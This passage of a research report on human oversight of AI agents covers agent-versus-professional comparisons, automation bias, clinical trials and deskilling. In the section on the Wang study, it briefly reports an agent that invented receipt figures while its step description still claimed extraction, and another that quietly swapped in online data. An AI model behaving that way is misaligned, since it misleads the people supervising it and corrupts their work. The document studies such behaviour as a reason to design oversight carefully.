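Anthropic could not see whether anyone used the results afterwards. It also left out non-interactive sessions, which make up a substantial share of Claude Code's activity. The 70% figure therefore excludes the sessions in which people have the fewest chances to intervene.

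### Professionals and agents on the same tasks

In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) compared how 48 professionals and four agent systems worked on 16 computer tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. They hired three qualified freelancers for each task and let them use any tools. They recorded the mouse clicks, keystrokes and agent actions, then converted them into comparable sequences of steps.

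People and agents used similar methods at a high level, sharing 83% of their steps, almost always in the same order. Within each step, however, the agents nearly always wrote programs, even for design work, while people used various visual tools such as spreadsheets and slide software. This affects supervision, because someone who builds a table by hand can see each change as she makes it. If a program produces the table all at once, she has to check it separately.

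The agents took 88.3% less time than people on tasks that both completed successfully, but their success rates were 32.5–49.5% lower. They used 2025 models, so the gap in success rates is out of date. Wang and colleagues' observations about how people fitted AI into their work are probably less dated.

The professionals used AI tools in about a quarter of their workflows. Most of those who used AI did so for a particular step, such as finding ideas for a logo, and they worked 24.3% faster than people without AI. Those who handed the whole task to AI worked 17.7% more slowly, largely because they had to review and debug the output.

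The second result comes from very few people. A quarter of the 48 workflows is about 12, and three quarters of those used AI for single steps, which leaves about three in the slower group. Wang and colleagues also suggest that less expert people were more likely to hand over whole tasks. The comparison is therefore a useful illustration of supervisory work but a poor estimate of how long it takes.

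The study also revealed a weakness in approving steps. In one task, an agent could not read the amounts in images of receipts, so it invented plausible numbers and put them in a spreadsheet. The step's description still referred to extracting data from the receipts, so a supervisor who approved steps by their descriptions would have seen nothing wrong. In another case, an agent had trouble reading the company reports it was given and searched online for other versions, which could have changed the data without the user's knowledge.

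In one small test, dividing the steps of a task between a person and an agent produced a better result. The agent had failed a data-analysis task because it could not navigate the folders. When a person collected the files first, the agent completed the analysis correctly, 68.7% faster than a person working alone.

### Evidence from outside the agent's developer

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, designed their own studies of Claude's usage data. Anthropic could review the results for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but the researchers were free to publish unwelcome findings. The researchers received only aggregated results. Only METR's study covers Claude Code, and its early findings concern time saved, not control.

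In November, the Stanford group published *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 249,834 chat conversations from April and May. The study applied the Human Agency Scale to what people did, whereas WORKBank had used it to rate what tasks needed. People led and AI assisted in 72% of conversations, while AI worked alone or with minimal human input in 18.2%. The latter share was 58.7% for making presentations and 42.9% for creating spreadsheets.

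These were ordinary chats, in which the user has to prompt each reply, so unsurprisingly, people usually led. Such chats are weak evidence about agents that work unattended for an hour. The researchers also tested each question for the AI classifier on only ten public conversations, rewording it until the classifier's answers matched their own.

Other companies' figures suggest that agents are common in technical work but that employers still restrict them. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 developers and technology professionals by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Use of agents at work had risen sharply in a year, but most organisations still limited the agents' autonomy, and 82% of respondents worried about accuracy and security. *Atria Dawn* (2026) reports that 713 of 739 research and development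 tasks (96.5%) at another AI developer involved AI. That figure counts any AI involvement, so it doesn't show who directed the work.

Close supervision becomes harder when one person has several agents. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, Fortune, 2026) reports that, in Anthropic's study of its own workforce, agents spent 80% of the time in Claude sessions waiting for human input. Just reading everything their agents wrote would take even non-technical employees about half the working week, so they have to choose what to read, whether or not they approve each step.

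However, an idle agent isn't necessarily a problem. Hochstein (2026) points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that Anthropic's paper does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. If an agent waits ten minutes while a lawyer thinks about its question, the delay may be worthwhile. Anthropic is also an unusual workplace, and its researchers caution against applying the results to other companies, according to Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales*.

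Reviewing an agent's work afterwards can also be difficult because the logs may not show which actions were the agent's. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (2026), which draws on data from the security company Nudge Security, reports that agents often use the login credentials of the employee who created them. The logs then show the employee's name for both the employee's actions and the agent's, so a manager may be unable to tell which of them changed a client's file. Nudge Security sells products that address this problem, but the problem follows directly from sharing credentials.

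### Law, finance and consulting

The evidence is much thinner outside software. Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* reports that business processes and operations accounted for 33.4% of sampled sessions with Cowork, the company's agent for general office work. Content creation made up 16.4% and software development 8.7%. These figures show that agents have spread well beyond programming, but not how often people approve steps, interrupt the agent or rewrite its results.

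Published examples from law mostly concern research and drafting. The Irish Times' *‘AI should give us more room for the human’* (2026) describes Jordan Quartey, a senior associate at the law firm Lewis Silkin, who uses the legal AI tool Harvey to gather a client's files, emails and the firm's earlier advice. Quartey can get further with a matter before asking senior colleagues for help. Quartey forms the judgement, although the documents Harvey retrieves will influence it.

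The Stanford data include many legal and financial questions, which had the highest stakes of any subject. About 24% of the legal and financial conversations concerned tasks that were irreversible or had major consequences, such as contracts, regulatory filings and financial decisions. But the sample of consumer accounts includes no data from business customers, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), so it leaves out law firms and banks that use Claude through company accounts.

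Across all subjects, people used the AI's output unchanged less often as the stakes rose. But they reworked it substantially in 60% of consequential conversations and only 52% of high-stakes ones, where they asked for explanations more often. Shao and colleagues interpret this both as close scrutiny and as a possible weakening of oversight. Either could be right, since someone who asks what an indemnity clause means may be checking the contract carefully or may not know enough to change it.

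Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that lawyers at Anthropic are processing more contracts and accounts-payable staff more invoices. This doesn't show whether staff still examine each invoice or only the ones an agent flags. Professionals can also be penalized for errors, as when courts sanctioned lawyers for filing invented citations.

Consulting has even less evidence of this kind. PwC Singapore requires specialists to approve drafts, but the rule doesn't show how they apply it. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles around AI. Such accounts can explain how companies divide the work, but they don't measure how often a lawyer, an auditor or a consultant overrules an agent.

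Many office workers do not yet oversee AI agents. In a Deloitte survey reported by The Irish Times, only one in four UK adults used AI at work daily. People most often used it to look up information, write emails, check facts and summarise.

### The same report produced in two ways

In the invented example of the report on the twelve bakeries, what the consultant decides depends on how she supervises the agent. She either approves each step or leaves the agent alone and reads the finished report. The agent can't read the scanned accounts for one bakery.

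| Decision | With step approval | With final review only |
|---|---|---|
| What question the report should answer | She decides at the start | She decides at the start |
| Which accounts to use | She approves the audited accounts and rejects the owners' forecast | The agent uses both; she can object when she sees the list of sources |
| What to do about the unreadable accounts | She asks the owners for a better copy | The agent fills in the average of the other eleven; she can correct this if she notices |
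| Which businesses to compare the bakeries with | She replaces an industrial bread maker with a local chain | The agent selects all of them; she can ask for a new comparison |
| How fast sales will grow | She chooses 3% a year | The agent chooses 5%; she can change it and have the figures recalculated |
| Whether to recommend the purchase | She decides before the agent drafts the conclusion | The agent drafts a recommendation; she accepts or changes it |
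| Whether to send the report | She decides | She decides |

With step approval, she makes all seven decisions. With final review, she makes the first and last, and can overturn the five the agent makes. She has the same decision authority over the report either way, because nothing reaches the client without her approval.

Some of the agent's decisions are easy to find in the finished report. The report would probably state the growth rate the agent chose, and she could question it. If annual sales are now €10 million, they would reach about €11.6 million after five years at 3% growth and €12.8 million at 5%. The invented figures for the twelfth bakery are harder to find because they look like the figures for the other eleven.

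Approving each step takes time. If the agent takes 150 actions and she spends 20 seconds on each, she needs 50 minutes, most of it to approve opening files, running routine calculations and formatting tables. She may also miss the important choices among them. If the agent asks for permission to "extract sales from the accounts", she could approve the step without learning that one set of accounts was unreadable. She would then have authorised the action without making the decision listed as hers in the table.

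She could instead let the agent run but require it to stop before it selects the comparison businesses, sets the growth rate or drafts a recommendation. For the accounts, she could forbid it to fill in missing figures and have a separate program check that every number matches a source document. She would then approve only a few steps and still make the decisions that matter most to her. But she has to know in advance which decisions those are, and an experienced consultant is more likely to know than someone writing her first valuation.

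## Whether human checking catches the system's errors

The consultant reads the finished report on the bakeries and can refuse to send it, but this protects her client only if she notices the invented sales figures. An approval step gives people a chance to catch errors, but only experiments can show how often they do.

### What a checker needs

Human oversight is effective against an error when the person can notice it, has the time and information to judge it, and has both the power and a reason to stop it. All of these conditions are necessary.

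Suppose an agent drafts a renewal for 10 mg of amlodipine when the patient has been taking 5 mg. If the screen shows only the new dose, even a careful physician with plenty of time may not notice the change. If the screen highlights the change but she can't open the hospital letter that might explain it, she can't tell whether it is a mistake. If the agent has already sent the prescription and the patient has taken a tablet, she can recognise the error but not prevent it. If signing takes one click while refusing means writing a justification and phoning the patient, she may sign despite her doubts.

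*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) gives a similar list: causal power, epistemic access (knowing enough about the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. Self-control includes staying focused on the task, so an exhausted reviewer may miss a problem even with the right facts and the right button in front of them.

A person with fitting intentions wants to do the job properly, but may still have good reasons not to intervene. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a specialist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst after an AI tool has flagged it as probable cancer. If she accepts the tool's output, the patient may undergo unnecessary and harmful treatment. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable if the tool turns out to be right. She suspects an error, can assess it and has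 the authority to reject the output, but accepting the output is safer for her.

Time is often the scarcest of the four. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes a proposal to give clinicians clear, limited checking duties, because clinicians in a rushed health system have little time to check everything carefully.

### Automation bias and justified reliance

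Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own check would have shown it wrong. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), research in aviation, medicine and the military largely attributes it to limited attention, since people skip their own check more often when they have a lot to think about. Language models may make the bias worse because their fluent explanations make an answer seem more credible.

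However, accepting an output without checking it can be sensible. In TechTarget's *AI shows promise in clinical reasoning, but human oversight remains critical*, Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, recalls counting blood cells under a microscope as a medical student, which took 30 minutes to an hour and was error-prone. A machine now does it more accurately, so checking its count by hand would be more likely to introduce an error than to find one.

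Automation bias and justified reliance look the same in an approval log or an agreement rate, such as the 91% in Utah. To tell them apart, researchers have to find out what people would have decided without the machine. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists reviewed cases with and without an AI model's predictions. The prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations (2.3%), and 12 of those met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. Accuracy fell with AI in 32 observations altogether, but it improved in more.

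The pathologists were therefore mostly right to rely on this model. But they may not have caught all of the other 108 wrong predictions, since they may have got some of those cases wrong without AI too. Pathologists who know they are in a trial may also check more carefully than they would in routine work.

Human checking works less well when the system's errors follow a pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. In another study it cites, explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained significant errors.

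### How rarely a reviewer meets an error

Suppose a reviewer checks 20 outputs a day, five days a week, and each output has the same independent chance of being wrong.

| | 1% of outputs wrong | 10% of outputs wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of errors | 1 a week | 2 a day |
| Chance that a day contains no error | 82% | 12% |
| Chance that a week contains no error | 37% | Less than 0.01% |

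With the system that errs 1% of the time, the reviewer will often have no errors to find for a whole week. She gets little practice at spotting them, and if she approved everything without reading it, her judgement would look good 99 times out of 100.

A more accurate system can be safer even if the reviewer becomes much less alert. If the system's error rate is 10% and she catches 80% of the errors, 20 errors per 1,000 outputs get past her. If the error rate is 1% and she catches only 30%, 7 get past her. But she then removes only 3 errors per 1,000 outputs instead of 80, so nearly all of the safety comes from the system's accuracy.

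### Clinicians with AI advice

Most clinical experiments compare clinicians with AI advice to clinicians without it. A meta-analysis of 52 studies found that clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, according to Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*. But fewer than half of the human–AI teams did better than both clinicians alone and AI alone.

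*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* also reports that the teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either the clinician or the AI handed the case to the other. Having an agent prepare a finished order for someone to sign is closer to a hand-off.

Several randomised trials suggest that physicians don't make full use of good advice. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, access to the language model GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning. According to the medical reference service epocrates, the median score was 92% for GPT-4 alone and 76% for physicians using it. The physicians must have rejected, overlooked or never asked for much of what the model could have provided. In a later trial of decisions about patient care, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took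 longer, and they did no better than GPT-4 alone.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a more collaborative arrangement would help. Physicians received the AI's opinion either before or after forming their own. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but according to *AI Consilium*, the collaboration again did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

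The scores from these trials are out of date because today's models are considerably stronger. But stronger models don't solve the problem of getting physicians to accept right answers and reject wrong ones.

### The Kenyan trial

Test scores don't show whether patients get better, so for *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) ran a trial in 16 clinics operated by the company Penda Health in and around Nairobi. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who are practitioners with a three-year diploma, to use the clinics' record system with or without an AI adviser. The adviser automatically gave advice on what the officer entered, so the AI was checking the clinician.

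Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The results are compatible with a modest benefit or none, and a large benefit is unlikely.

Experts who reviewed 2,000 consultations rated the AI group's diagnoses, notes and treatment plans more highly. This fits an earlier study at Penda, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), in which officers with AI made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Better decisions may not have changed the outcome much because most patients recover anyway and many things outside the clinic affect the rest. Or the AI may have improved the written record more than the care.

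The trial also shows how clinicians respond when a machine flags possible errors in their work. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the adviser's most serious alerts and rated 91.8% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 71.6% of the officers' responses unjustified.

The officers' usual mistake was to pass over sound advice, which is the opposite of automation bias. Some may have known something about the patient that was not in the record. The panel rated only 42 of the alerts as unsafe or inappropriate to any degree, so the trial provides little evidence of how well officers catch bad advice.

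### Results across many kinds of task

The clinical pattern also appears in a much larger body of experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. They measured differences in standard deviations so that results from different tests could be compared. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, a medium-sized improvement. But in the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

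This benchmark is demanding because an employer may not know beforehand whether the person or the AI is better at a task. Picking the higher of two measured averages also inflates the benchmark slightly, since the higher one is more likely to have been raised by chance. But with 50 measurements in each group and no real difference between them, this would add only about 0.08.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), an earlier meta-analysis by the same researchers, covered mostly older, non-generative systems and showed more clearly when teams fail. When the people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed the people alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). People who are better at a task are probably also better at telling which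 of the AI's answers to reject.

The newer analysis found better results where people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different sub-tasks. This is promising, but Vaccaro and colleagues caution that such comparisons don't establish causes, because the experiments also differed in other ways. AI agents did the searching and data extraction for the analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

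### Factory inspection and professional review

These averages are a poor guide to factory inspection. *AutoAnalysis* included only generative AI, not simple predictive models and classifiers, so it would exclude many systems that pass or reject painted parts. The pathology trial is a closer comparison, because pathologists and inspectors both look for visible signs of a fault. But an inspector may have only seconds for each part, and the pathology results don't show how many defects she would catch at that speed.

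A plant can measure how many of the AI's errors its inspectors catch by mixing parts with known defects into normal production. If the AI passes 50 of these parts and an inspector stops 35 of them, her detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 81%. The defective parts should be added a few at a time, because an inspector who suddenly sees many defects will probably become more alert than usual.

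*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the 2024 meta-analysis found human–AI teams lost performance on decisions but gained on creating content. In knowledge work, drafting a contract with AI is mostly creation, while checking the finished contract for mistakes is a decision. A lawyer who drafts better with AI may therefore be no better at catching the AI's errors. The same could be true of a developer who writes code with an agent and then reviews code the agent wrote alone.

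Software companies can test their reviewers much as a factory can, by inserting known bugs into code. This is harder in law, where experts may disagree about whether a clause is a mistake, and in analytical work, where a forecast may take years to prove wrong. Invented figures are an exception, because a reviewer can compare them with the source documents.

None of the experiments described here measures how often inspectors, developers or lawyers stop an agent's error before it takes effect, so applying the clinical results to their work is an inference.

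### When the system acts

Even the clinical trials mostly tested systems that give advice, which has no effect until a person acts on it. The rate at which people caught errors in that advice could therefore make an agent that acts by itself seem safer than it is.

An agent's error may also become harder to see as the work goes on. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* points out that a wrong judgement can become part of a chain of execution, evaluation and replanning. For example, if a maintenance agent wrongly attributes a pump's vibration to a bearing, its purchase request, technician booking and shutdown plan will all be consistent with that diagnosis, so a planner who checks them against one another will not find the error.

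There is little direct evidence on clinical agents. Like Baydili and colleagues, Ardic (2026) found little prospective evaluation in routine care. According to the Hindustan Times article, the autonomous system MIRA correctly diagnosed 87.8% of 311 cases in simulated health records, compared with 78.1% for physicians. This comparison doesn't show whether physicians supervising MIRA would have corrected its mistakes or added new ones.

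*Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment with a system that acts, although outside the three sectors. Participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, than those who had a choice. These results describe participants' perceptions, not how often they detected errors, but they suggest that taking away an overseer's power to intervene may also make her feel that she understands less of what is happening.

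A trial could settle the question for medicine by giving the same agent to three groups of patients. Physicians would approve every action beforehand in one group, review actions afterwards in another, and only set the operating limits in the third. The researchers would count the harmful actions that reached patients and the good actions that physicians blocked. UpDoc, which the US Food and Drug Administration cleared in 2025, would be a suitable agent to test. It tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take, within targets and limits that a clinician sets.

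### Checking after launch

A reviewer who catches errors in a trial may miss them a year later, and the system may change as well. Baydili and colleagues note that a model's behaviour can shift without anyone modifying it, because the patients, the equipment or the incoming data have changed. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* reports that one AI system for diagnosing COVID-19 averaged about 0.70 over 19 weeks of use but varied between 0.66 and 0.74, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

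A review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments found that none reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after launch, although nearly all the projects had involved doctors during development and testing. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, concludes from this review that oversight ends once the software goes live. That is too strong a conclusion, because a hospital may monitor its software without describing this in a paper, and 12 studies are a small sample.

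Other evidence suggests that monitoring after launch is patchy. In a national sample of US hospitals, 58.1% monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024, but most of these did not continuously check for changes in performance. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, which examined existing reviews, concludes that governance after launch exists but is not fully specified and is applied unevenly.

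Monitoring the software doesn't show whether people are still checking its work. A hospital could track a model's accuracy every day without learning that physicians had stopped reading its drafts. Research has a similar gap, since most of the 140 studies reviewed in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* used short-term measures of task performance and few tested accountability or patient safety.

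### How a reviewer can make results worse

Reviewers also reject outputs that were right. Suppose a reviewer corrects 70% of a system's errors but wrongly changes 2% of its correct outputs.

| Per 1,000 outputs | 1% of outputs wrong | 10% of outputs wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errors without a reviewer | 10 | 100 |
| Errors she corrects | 7 | 70 |
| Correct outputs she spoils | About 20 | 18 |
| Errors after review | About 23 | 48 |

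A person who checks both systems with the same skill halves the weaker system's errors but more than doubles the stronger system's. To avoid increasing the stronger system's errors, she would have to introduce mistakes into no more than about 0.7% of its correct outputs.

The invented numbers show only that this can happen, but the experiments suggest that it does. Physicians using GPT-4 scored well below GPT-4 alone, and the Kenyan officers often did not follow sound advice. epocrates reports that people were averse to algorithms in 75% of studies of algorithmic advice, and that highly expert decision-makers were the most averse. Hiring better experts may therefore not solve the problem. As AI improves, it will also outperform people at more tasks, and combinations of people and AI did worst on tasks where AI outperformed people.

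*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* limits this conclusion to decisions whose results can be evaluated, where the AI already outperforms the human and nobody has deliberately designed how the two work together. Under those conditions, the case for letting the AI decide alone is strong, at least if the aim is to get the most answers right.

One objection is that errors differ in severity. If one of the 7 errors the reviewer corrects would have killed a patient, while the 20 outputs she spoils each lead only to an extra phone call, her review is worth having. But she has to catch the fatal error, and she has the least practice at catching rare errors. Trials are unlikely to settle the matter soon. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that a trial could need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions. When people can specify a danger in advance,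 such as a dose above a known maximum, an automatic block is more dependable than a tired reviewer.

A better argument for human review is that people may have information the system lacks. Many experiments use written cases, which give the physician and the AI the same facts and so remove one of the physician's main advantages. Thomas Buckley, who co-wrote a study in which AI models outperformed physicians on several reasoning tasks, told TechTarget that physicians may also need to examine the patient, which AI often can't do. David Liebovitz of Northwestern University added that AI still can't gather and assess some cues from tone of voice and body language. Likewise, a technician standing beside a pump may hear that the noise comes from the motor rather than the bearing.

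This argument supports review only by someone who has information the system lacks. A physician who reads the agent's summary of a patient she has never met has less information than the agent, and her changes are more likely to be for the worse. A hospital could ask reviewers what information they have that the system lacks before they override it, but the question would have to be short enough not to discourage justified overrides.

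Some decisions also have no correct answer for a reviewer to check against. The Hindustan Times article points out that automated diagnosis can't settle whether a patient can afford a treatment, can tolerate it or wants it. Similarly, a legal client may prefer a modest settlement now to a better chance of winning in court in three years. Accuracy scores leave out such preferences, so a reviewer could lower the score and still make the decision the patient or client wanted. Physicians and lawyers can misjudge these preferences too, so the remedy is to ask the patient or client before the agent chooses, not just to have a professional sign off at the end.

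## Workload, skill and discretion after tasks are delegated

People who check an agent's work mostly learned to judge it by doing that work themselves. Delegation changes how much work they have left, which skills they keep in practice, and how much discretion they have, meaning the freedom to choose what to do, when and how. A person can gain in one of these respects and lose in another.

Suppose an agent takes over discharge planning on a hospital ward, booking transport, ordering take-home drugs and writing to family doctors. The nurse who used to do this has less paperwork, but she also gets less practice at noticing when a patient has nobody at home to help him wash. If the agent decides who leaves first, she also loses discretion over her morning. If she instead set the order of discharges and the agent's operating limits, she would have more discretion than before, but perhaps also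 more work, because she would have to check every letter.

### What German physicians and nurses expect

Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, interviewed 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany between November 2025 and February 2026. They sent requests to 30 clinics and departments, and interested staff volunteered. Each video interview lasted 30 to 45 minutes and began with a standard briefing that described agentic AI as pursuing goals autonomously and starting or coordinating actions. The interviewers then asked open questions about workload, responsibility, autonomy and well-being. Agentic AI was not yet in routine use where the participants worked, so most of their comments about it are expectations.

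The researchers developed five themes from the transcripts:

- AI would move from assisting decisions to organising work.
- Automation would redistribute work rather than remove it.
- Staff would delegate actions but keep the responsibility for them.
- Working conditions could improve or get worse.
- Meaningful human control would depend on the organisation, including its rules, training and staff involvement.

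Mache and colleagues use the term "second-order workload" for the work of supervising a system, as distinct from the original task: monitoring what the agent does, checking whether it was appropriate, correcting errors and handling exceptions. One nurse expected automatic documentation to give her more time with patients, but she would still want to check what the system had entered. Another nurse thought it would be hard to stop thinking about work after a shift, because the system would keep running and might need her attention.

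Physicians and nurses agreed on most points but stressed different things. Nurses said more about checking, time with patients and having to step in when an agent did something wrong. Physicians said more about being held responsible for bad outcomes, and some hoped that less routine work would make the job more meaningful. The sample was 25 volunteers, so these differences don't show that the two professions differ in general.

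Some participants feared that they would slowly lose control over how their work was organised, while others expected a new role validating the agent's work and handling exceptions. Participants were generally more willing to delegate scheduling and documentation than clinical judgement.

The interviews are good evidence of what clinicians worry about, although the briefing may have influenced their answers. The interviews can't show whether supervisory work would cancel out the time saved, because nobody measured either one.

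### Whether delegation reduces work

Some studies have found lower workloads. Sánchez's *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reviews a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to mammogram reading with AI support or to the usual reading by two radiologists. The screen-reading workload was 44% lower in the AI group, and its radiologists found more cancers. Mache and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of software that drafts clinical notes from conversations with patients. It found lower mental workload (moderate certainty) and less burnout (low certainty).

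Most measurements in office work are of output. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) cites studies in which AI helped call-centre staff resolve 15% more issues and consultants complete 12.2% more tasks. At that rate, a consultant could finish an eight-hour day's tasks in a little over seven hours. But if her manager gives her more tasks instead, she works the same hours and makes more decisions. Workers in WORKBank most often wanted automation because it would free up time for high-value work, but whether they get that time depends largely on their employer.

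Supervising AI can also use up the time it saves. The few professionals in Wang and colleagues' study who handed whole tasks to AI took longer than those who worked without it, and Anthropic's non-technical staff would need about half the working week to read everything their agents wrote. There is therefore much better evidence that AI speeds up particular tasks than that it makes a working week lighter. To find out whether office work becomes more intense, researchers would need to follow the same people before and after they delegate tasks and record their hours, interruptions and evening work.

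Delegation also changes which parts of a job people still do. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience Between Developing Software With and Without* (2026), programmers reported that with AI they put less effort into breaking problems into parts, and used documentation and debuggers (tools for tracing errors) less. Breaking a problem into parts involves deciding how to build the program, so a programmer who stops doing it may lose some discretion as well as practice. The researchers don't know whether this skill is still important for someone directing an AI system, and the survey relied on programmers' own accounts rather than observing their work.

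### Endoscopists with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can take over part of the search by marking suspicious spots on the screen, though it is not an agent.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. Each had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the introduction, the centres used the software on some days and not on others. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from about three months before the introduction and three months after.

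The endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% afterwards (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

The study had no comparison group of endoscopists who never used AI, so other changes that winter could explain the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists, raising the number of examinations from 795 to 1,382. The endoscopists may have hurried more, but the researchers had no data on how long they spent looking. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, which could partly be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results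 to be followed by more ordinary ones.

In examinations with AI, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the original 28.4%, although this difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. If the endoscopists had only become worse at searching unaided, the software would probably have made up for it when it was on. The lower rate both with and without AI suggests that something else, such as different patients or more hurried examinations, may have contributed.

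*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 Norwegian endoscopists. Each endoscopist worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure doctors can record without waiting for laboratory results.

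| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4%, on days when the AI was off |
| Norway, 6 experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2%, after the AI was removed |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3%, after the AI was removed |

The Norwegian results show no clear loss or gain of unaided skill. For experienced endoscopists, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The 95% confidence interval ran from 24% lower to 12% higher, so a modest loss is still possible. Results for the inexperienced endoscopists are harder to interpret because they were gaining experience throughout the study and three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

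Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the studies differ because the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days. They may have got used to waiting for the software's marks, a habit that could fade once the software is gone. If so, they still had the ability to find adenomas but were using it less. This would be reassuring about doctors' long-term competence, but less so about sudden system failures, when a person has to take over while still used to relying on the system.

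Evidence from trainees is more favourable to AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that endoscopists who trained with AI performed better later, but it was a retrospective study of only six people. Sánchez concludes that the evidence on reliance does not establish how large or lasting the harm is. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) criticised the Polish study in a letter with the same title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In a reply to them and other critics, Budzyń and two co-authors called their own work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for better trials.

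### Learning to program with AI

In research at Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin tested whether using AI makes people learn a new skill less well. They randomly assigned 52 programmers to work with or without an AI chat assistant. All used Python regularly, but none had used Trio, a library of Python code for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, and the assistant could supply complete answers on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. It tested debugging, reading code and understanding concepts, which the researchers considered most relevant to overseeing code written by AI.

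Programmers who used AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 than those who didn't, or about 15% of the marks. The paper and Anthropic's summary both give the gap as 17%, and the summary puts the averages at 50% with AI and 67% without. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The score gap was widest on debugging questions, probably because the programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them.

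Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
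| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
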